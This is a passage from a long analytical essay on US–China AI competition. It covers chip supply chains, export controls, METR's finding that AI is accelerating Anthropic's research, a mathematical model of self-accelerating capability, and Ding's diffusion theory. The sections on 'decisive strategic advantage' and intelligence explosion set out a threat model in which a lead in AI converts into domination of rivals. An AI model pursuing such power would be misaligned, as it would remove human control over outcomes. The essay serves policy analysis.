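# US–China Competition in AI: Race, Marathon or Two-Power Structure

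## The two leading AI powers and what they compete over

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, organisations in the United States released 50 notable AI models and those in China released 30, while South Korea came third with five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes these counts from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, so they are a rough guide and not a complete count. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each withholds from the other some of what AI depends on. The two governments also talk to each other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the third time that year, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

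Is this contest a race, a marathon, or a lasting structure with two powers at the top? Each description has serious people behind it.

Calling the competition a race implies that the first country to reach some level of AI capability gains economic and military advantages that the other cannot undo. In May 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of the need "to win the AI race", as quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

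If the competition is a marathon, the winner is the country that uses AI most thoroughly across its economy over several decades, regardless of who invents the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this a "diffusion marathon" in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview first published in the South China Morning Post. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology within one economy.

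In a two-power structure, both countries stay well ahead of everyone else and each leads in different parts of AI, but neither wins. Colin Kahl, director of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, calls this asymmetric AI bipolarity and made the case for it in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs.

It matters which of these pictures is right because governments act on them. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, treated the competition as a race when the administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, arguing that the United States had to "maintain as large a lead as possible". Ryan Hass, who recounts this in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, thinks the reasoning fails because Washington has little control over how fast China advances. Sacks talked about winning the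 race to defend *selling* advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. So belief in a race does not by itself settle which chips to sell, but it does give governments a reason to avoid delay. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation, as Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

People who see the competition as a marathon would set different priorities. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of competition and needs a national strategy for spreading AI through its own economy. If the two powers are going to lead side by side for a long time, how they coexist matters in itself. Hass wants both governments to accept that situation and agree on limits on harmful uses of AI. He warns that if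 they see only a race, each will interpret every move by the other as a threat.

The descriptions can also be combined. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs argues that the United States and China are in a race, while every other country is in a different contest, where AI only has to be good enough. Much of his argument depends on what it physically takes to produce AI.

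### From a chatbot's answer back to the mine

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to build and use AI: minerals and energy, chipmaking tools, chips, data centres, models and applications.

According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), American companies lead in AI software and the commercial tools around it, while China leads in "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot is an example of AI software. Its window in the Airbnb app is the application, the only layer that guests see.

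Airbnb's application passes a guest's message to a model, the trained program that composes the reply. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that Airbnb relies on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American company's customers may therefore be getting their answers from a Chinese model. American companies still lead in models overall. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Google 12, compared with Alibaba's 11. American companies also lead in frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. In *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race*, an episode of the podcast What Comes Next with Mira Rapp-Hooper, Kahl puts them ahead there even though he argues against the idea of a race.

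AI models run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with the cooling and power supply to keep them going. A company can build its own or rent capacity over the internet, known as "the cloud". According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. The United States has 5,427 data centres, against 529 in Germany and 449 in China. Stanford HAI warns that these counts ignore the size of each building and the computing capacity inside it, and Germany's rank above China suggests that these omissions matter.

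The servers run on AI chips. Those designed by Nvidia, a Californian company, provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips and virtually every other leading AI chip. Späth puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92%, but that figure comes partly from a 2021 study, so it is safer to read it as "nearly all". High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other firms, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, then package and test the finished chips.

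TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that it cannot build itself. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and ASML, a Dutch company, supplies almost all of them. Because they contain critical American components, Washington has a say in what ASML may sell to China.

Minerals are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, polishing powders and many electronic parts. China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine them, Späth reports, so even ore mined in other countries is mostly refined in China.

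AI needs energy at every stage, from the refinery to the data centre. According to CSIS, China generated 9.5 million gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, nearly a third of the world's total and more than double American output. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as New York state draws at its peak.

No country dominates every layer of this stack. Späth thinks only the United States and China could realistically hope to secure all the layers for themselves, however much anyone else is willing to spend.

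### Training a model, running it, and adding up the chips

A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text, has it predict the next fragment of a word (a "token"), measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For the leading models, this process uses tens of trillions of tokens and can take more than 100 days. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

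When a model is run, which is called inference, chips calculate the reply to a user's question one token at a time, without changing the model's parameters. One answer uses very little energy compared with a training run, but the answers add up, at a rate that depends heavily on the model. The most power-hungry training runs in Stanford HAI's data, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts. At 100 megawatts, a 100-day run would use 240 gigawatt-hours. That is enough for about 570 billion short queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about 0.42 watt-hours each, but only about 11 billion medium-length prompts to GPT-5 on its high setting, at about 21.9 watt-hours each. A service handling a few hundred million such GPT-5 prompts a day would use that much energy in a month or two.

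This is one reason to expect the balance to shift. Späth cites a forecast from the property firm JLL that running models, which accounted for about a quarter of demand for data-centre capacity in 2025, will overtake training by 2030.

Training and running AI models both require compute, or computing capacity. Because chips differ so much in speed, a country's or company's total compute is usually measured in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts as one, and a chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two.

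Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, and if that pace has held it will pass 50 million around the end of 2026. These figures are uncertain because they are estimated from company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports rather than from a count of chips. The unit is also limited, since it measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as roughly one H100 because it calculates at about the same rate, but it has much more memory, and faster memory, which makes it better for running large models.

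### Open weights and export controls

After training a model, a developer decides who gets its parameters. The most common choice in 2025, made for 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data, was to keep the parameters and sell access. The customer's software then sends text to the developer's system over the internet and gets text back. A developer can instead publish the parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, although some licences forbid commercial use or attach other conditions. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so a company can use them without sending its customers' messages to Alibaba.

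An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. The developers of 80 of those 95 models did not release the training code, and only four models came with fully open-source code. People can therefore use and modify a typical open-weight model but cannot reproduce its training.

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). For years, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet, which is called remote access. American officials moved to restrict this in November 2026.

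China also controls exports of certain rare earths and other critical minerals, but it has suspended some of these controls until January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

Controls like these work best on physical goods that have to be shipped. They work less well on open-weight models, which people in any country can download the day they are published.

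### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

The entries below on the two most recent summits draw partly on Chinese state media: Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) for September and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) for November. An American report, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), confirms the main AI item from September.

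- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
- 7 October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a strong model that it developed under those restrictions.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race".
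- October 2025: China greatly widens the rare-earth export controls that it introduced in April.
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agree a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, which pauses the wider controls.
- December 2025: Trump decides to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, the first of their three meetings by the end of November.
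- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree on an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department issues its rule on remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: In Shenzhen, Xi calls for coordination to keep AI under human control.
- December 2026: The G20 summit is due in Miami, where Ng expects Trump and Xi to meet again.

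## When a contest is a race, and whether this one has a finish line

A contest is a race if the competitors want the same thing, there is a point at which one of them has reached it, and most of the reward goes to whoever gets there first. Carmakers compete hard but are not in a race, because the company with the best car this year has to compete again next year, and its rivals keep selling cars in the meantime.

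The contest to reach the Moon was more like a race. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same destination, and the United States got there in July 1969. The reward for winning is harder to identify, since, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* points out, both countries then gave up on sending people any further into space for decades.

The usual candidates for a finish line in AI are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. Either would be a finish line if a country that reached it second could never catch up. Axios fairly objects that no two companies agree on what counts as "smart", but a finish line could exist even if nobody knew where it was.

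### Two American versions of the race

When Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said of the AI race, "America is going to win it." The 23-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations, according to the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng in *China's AI Strategy*. On its first page, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It also compares winning this race to winning the space race.

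However, no ecosystem is large enough to end the contest, and the country with the largest one in 2027 could lose that position by 2030. Sacks similarly described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Both are goals in a contest for market share, which, like competition in the car industry, has no finish line.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race with China back to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.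 Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three beliefs spread among Biden's advisers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. Someone who holds all three has a strong reason to deny China chips. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, notes in *2025 letter* (2025) that if they were right, it would barely matter if export controls pushed Chinese companies to invent their own chips, because the contest would be over in years and a new chip industry takes decades.

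Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Trump's administration still spoke of a race with China, as the previous administration had, but the race was now mostly about exports rather than AGI.

Transformer's account leaves little doubt that the companies telling the story have benefited from it. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped Biden's policy. But a claim can be true even if companies profit from it, so the case for a finish line has to be judged on its merits.

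### The argument for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival; Bostrom's own phrase was "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the case for racing China looks simple but contains several premises that need separate examination. Applied to the United States and China, there are four:

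1. AI systems begin to do AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. The leader's gap over its rival then grows.
3. The rival cannot copy the leader's advances in time.
4. The leader turns its capability into power before the rival can respond.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole argument has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Someone can therefore think each step is more likely than not to hold and still expect the argument to fail. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance for the whole argument is about 6%. A government might reasonably worry about a 6% chance of domination by a rival, but it would plan differently than if it were sure of that outcome.

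### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Until recently, most of the evidence on this was what AI companies chose to disclose. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a study of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR's team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

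METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear criteria for success. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

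The number is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

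Faster progress supports the argument only if AI is the cause. Companies have also been spending more on compute, which alone could speed up progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR was confident this spending did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but described that figure as very uncertain. People were still in charge of the work, and METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

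Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Five days later Anthropic went further, disclosing in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for prospective investors, that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a company-wide doubling of the pace of progress is enough to meet the threshold if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and it based its decision on "what we expect from future models". It did not name those models or publish the forecasts.

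Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was already a close call in the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July. Zinner adds that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

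One leading American company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AI is probably the main cause. The argument for a decisive advantage also requires the acceleration to compound, with each better model producing the next one sooner.

Close observers disagree about when that might happen. At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted a debate between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, which he summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).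 Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. He still gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which would transform the contest within about two years. Kokotajlo put that chance at more than 50%.

### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose Chinese developers can do everything American developers can do, but six months later. How far behind that leaves them depends on how AI progresses over time.

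If C(t) is the leader's capability in month t, a follower six months behind has capability C(t − 6), and the leader is ahead by the ratio C(t) / C(t − 6). If capability grows exponentially, as e^(kt), this ratio is e^(6k), which stays constant as both improve. With a doubling every 12 months, for example, the leader is always 1.41 times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that better AI makes AI research faster, so that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to capability. In symbols, dC/dt = C²/A, where A is a constant. The solution is C = A/(T − t), a curve that shoots up towards infinity at some month T. The leader is now ahead by

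(T − t + 6) / (T − t).

| Months before T | Leader ÷ follower, self-accelerating growth | Leader ÷ follower, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.41 |

The delay is six months in every row, but the amount the leader gets done in that time changes. On the self-accelerating curve, capability doubles between 24 and 12 months before T, doubles again in the next six months, and again in the three after that. This is the best argument that a small lead could become a huge one. It also shows why today's gap would be a poor guide, since the follower looks quite close two years before T.

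The model depends on large assumptions. Capability cannot become infinite, so a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, must pull it below the model's curve before T. If capability stops growing three months before T, the ratio never exceeds 3, and it falls back to 1 when the follower reaches the same plateau six months later. If growth instead becomes a steady exponential at the rate reached by then, the ratio climbs to about 7 and stays there for as long as that growth lasts. That growth cannot last forever either, so under the model the leader has a period of superiority, which becomes a permanent lead only if the leader does something irreversible during it.

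It also assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind. Copying could shorten the delay, and a shortage of chips could lengthen it. With a three-month delay, the ratio one month before T is 4 instead of 7. A lead can also grow without any runaway process if only one side benefits from AI research assistants. In the ordinary exponential case, capability doubles every 12 months on both sides. If the leader starts six months ahead and only it switches to doubling every six months, after a year it is 2.8 times as capable as the follower, who then needs 18 months to reach the level the leader has already attained.

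Finally, the model treats capability as a single number whose ratios are meaningful, but nobody knows how much of an advantage being "seven times as capable" would bring in a laboratory, let alone in a war.

The data show that progress has sped up, but they do not yet show a curve with a T in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well each predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that could raise the pace once and leave it at the new level. The doubling at Anthropic could also be a single step. If both countries took such a step, the constant ratio in the example would rise from 1.41 to 2 and stay there.

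Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, doubt that they ever will. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will limit AI. METR's findings are some reason to doubt that these limits will matter in the short run, since its researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Even if AI does start to improve itself, Arbel and Tokson expect a rival to catch up soon after its own systems reach the same stage. They may well be right about that and still overlook the danger in the period before the rival catches up. In the model, a follower that starts the same process six months later catches up once growth levels off, but is far behind until then.

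### Keeping a lead and using it

It would be hard to keep a rival from catching up sooner. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, so every competitor knew where to put its effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, estimates in his Asia Society paper *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American lead in models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

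In some technologies, a lead can last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, and attribute these lasting leads to the factories and hands-on manufacturing skill required. AI know-how spreads more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

A good reply to the o1 example is that o1 was on sale, so competitors could see what it did. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would reveal much less. Under the argument for a decisive advantage, a leader would do this once AI is good at AI research. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's report as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that its methods would help others and that it can keep at least some of them secret.

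Sceptics often bring up the atomic bomb. The US nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and Graylin uses this to argue that rivals would reproduce AGI too. Wang similarly argues that if American companies built a superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be close behind, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen replies to Wang that the answer depends on which war one has in mind. Who got the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race would then depend partly on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival, though their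 leaders were holding summits in 2026.

The four years are not a perfect comparison. A believer in self-accelerating AI would answer that the value of a lead depends on how much the leader can do with the time, and that six months near T could be worth more than four years of building bombs by hand. But the same history is also awkward for that view, because the United States spent those four years as the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made and did not use them to impose its will on the Soviet Union.

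According to Wang, those who believe the AI race has a finish line imagine reaching it through cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's ability to command its forces, or through a scientific lead that grows until nobody can challenge it. Arbel and Tokson think that a lasting military victory would in practice mean conquering China, destroying its capacity to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them.

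Graylin's more mundane objection is that a lead of weeks or months could disappear before the American military approved the model, unless Washington was willing to use an untested system in an all-out first strike. The military can take over 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work, and it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

A government could waive its own approval rules in an emergency, but China would still have nuclear weapons, and only a few of them would need to survive an attack. The step from capability to power is therefore the weakest part of the argument, at least for a lead of months. Arbel and Tokson concede that a superintelligence might find strategies that no human can conceive of or counter. If so, this objection fails, but it also becomes impossible to estimate how likely success would be.

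The economic prize looks even less likely to go to a single winner. AI products have few network effects, which make a social network more useful as more people join, so customers can switch when something better or cheaper comes along. Graylin cites data from Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose among models, where the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. The leader in such a market can make a great deal of money, but it does not lock out its competitors.

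### Does China want the same thing?

A race also needs a shared goal. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Chan, a fellow at Brookings, described them as treating AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, improves over time and can be used in most sectors. They want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

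Chinese official documents mostly support this. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the "AI+" plan, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, and quoted China's main economic planning agency comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This may be a weaker commitment than it seems, because the Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

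Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Transformer reports that the head of Zhipu AI does too. But these companies have much less to spend on it than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

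Transformer treats the low spending as a reason to discount the talk. Chan's explanation, that export controls and a shortage of capital limit what Chinese companies can buy, at least partly weakens that argument. Even a company that badly wanted AGI would work on efficiency and cheap models if it could not get enough chips, so its spending reflects what it can buy as much as what it wants to build. Transformer also points out that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one national project. But American companies reached the frontier without such a project, so its absence in China is weak evidence of what Chinese companies are trying to do.

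Chinese scientists also differ over how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there and argues that a general AI has to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, agrees that it needs a body. Zhu and Yao share Silicon Valley's goal and disagree with it about the method, though this disagreement is sometimes taken as evidence that China is not in the race.

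Graylin describes the mismatch with a game called the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares, the practical uses of AI. Graylin thinks this is the worst position for the Americans. But a lone hunter in the game never catches the stag, so the analogy holds only if one country can't build a superintelligence by itself and keep it. The two sides disagree about whether that is true.

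The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to AGI, but that several of the Chinese companies most able to build it want to do so. Their aims matter because companies train the leading models in both China and the US. But even Graylin, who stresses how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete with one another, accepts that Beijing can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

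Beijing's goal could change, too. Arbel and Tokson warn that believing in a race can create one, because each country takes the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. If Chinese leaders came to think that an American company was close to a decisive advantage, they would have good reason to want AGI first, or at least not to be far behind.

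## The marathon view: putting AI to use across an economy

Beijing's focus on practical uses makes most sense if a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. In this marathon view, a few months' lead in models matters little if companies need twenty years to reorganise around them.

Some writers use "marathon" in other senses. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the American consultancy American Global Strategies, calls the AI race "a marathon, not a sprint" to argue that the United States should keep up its effort for years. But the country with the best models could still win a long contest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In that contest, a country could adopt AI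 faster than its rival and still lose if it coped worse with those harms.

Ding claims that adoption decides the outcome, and RAND and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, agree. CNAS expects the largest long-term benefits to go to countries that "bridge the gap between invention and widespread societal adoption". Wang takes a position in between. He wants the United States to "win the AI future", as quoted by the Lowy Institute, which requires both good reasoning models and companies and workers who use them.

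Many people add that China is ahead in adoption. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told a Brookings podcast that while Americans look at benchmarks, the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor". *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a Chinese commentary from Caixin Global, also credits China with "mass implementation". But the theory that adoption could decide the contest does not imply that China is ahead in adoption, and Ding, who has done most to develop the theory, thinks the United States is better placed.

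### Ding's theory and his three cases

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues against leading-sector theory, the idea that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as chemicals or consumer electronics. A government that believes this theory will fund elite research and try to stop its best inventions from leaking abroad.

Ding thinks the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, whose benefits come from use in many ordinary industries. At first they do little for productivity, because someone has to work out how each kind of business should use them. That work depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". Links between universities and companies also help, by carrying new methods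 into everyday work. A country with both can spread the technology across most of its economy, and its productivity then grows faster than its rivals' for decades.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, go through the historical cases behind this:

- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** Britain led because machinery spread across many industries. Its mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night, helped to train the engineers who made that possible.
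- **The United States in the Second.** Germany had the star chemists, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. It also applied basic chemical processes in more industries than Germany did.
- **The United States and Japan in the Third.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so leading-sector theory predicts that Japan should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through the American economy, particularly in services.

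The Japanese case is the most useful of the three, because leading-sector theory makes a clear prediction there and gets it wrong.

Ding limits what he claims for the theory. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book is about how technology drove a country's rise, where it did, and doesn't try to explain everything that made Britain a great power. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he accepts that being first may matter more for military power and for control of supply chains. The theory is therefore an alternative to the economic version of the race, but much less of an answer to the military one. Ding could be right about growth even if a lead in models brought a decisive military advantage.

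### Does China adopt technology slowly?

In the same testimony, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and separated the indicators about innovation from those about diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average on diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

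The United States also led on other measures. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese share. Ding counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. That is a rough test of whether a university can train ordinary AI engineers, but the gap is large.

All this evidence predates ChatGPT. Ding told the senators in 2023 that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind, and the gap is now a matter of months. That misjudgement was about innovation rather than adoption, but it shows how quickly an assessment of Chinese AI can go out of date. He repeated his argument about adoption in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), still relying on China's slow uptake of technologies such as industrial software and smart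 sensors. China may well be slow to adopt AI too, but only evidence on AI adoption itself can show whether it is.

Ding's critics also question the theory itself. David Kang (in Drezner et al.) doubts that diffusion explains Japan's failure to catch up. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and Kang thinks it grew complacent and avoided economic reform. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan got close on both. In the early 1990s, Japan's output reached 71% of the American total and about 85% of the American level per person. China's output is now around 65% of the American total, and it is much further behind per person than Japan was.

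Ding's reply shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but it does not show that slow diffusion, rather than complacency, stopped Japan. Three cases are too few to rule out explanations like Kang's, though Ding also compares a larger group of countries statistically, looking at software skills and the spread of computers.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise an objection that matters more for predicting what happens with AI. They want to know in advance which institutions will spread a technology well, because otherwise it is too easy to credit whatever institutions the winner had. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this. Night lectures helped spread technology in one century and computer science degrees did in another, and nobody can be sure what will spread AI. Daniel Drezner adds that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify beforehand, and that few politicians will plan for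 benefits decades away. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary, and that governments can at least learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's engineering talent.

The theory therefore supports measuring adoption more strongly than it supports trusting anyone's forecast of who will win. But adoption is also difficult to measure. The historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake, "and according to whose metrics?" China's main AI policy illustrates the problem.

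### AI Plus: 70% of what?

On 26 August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan. The name refers to combining AI with an industry, as in "AI plus manufacturing". Its stated aim is the "broad and deep integration" of AI, according to CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and global cooperation.

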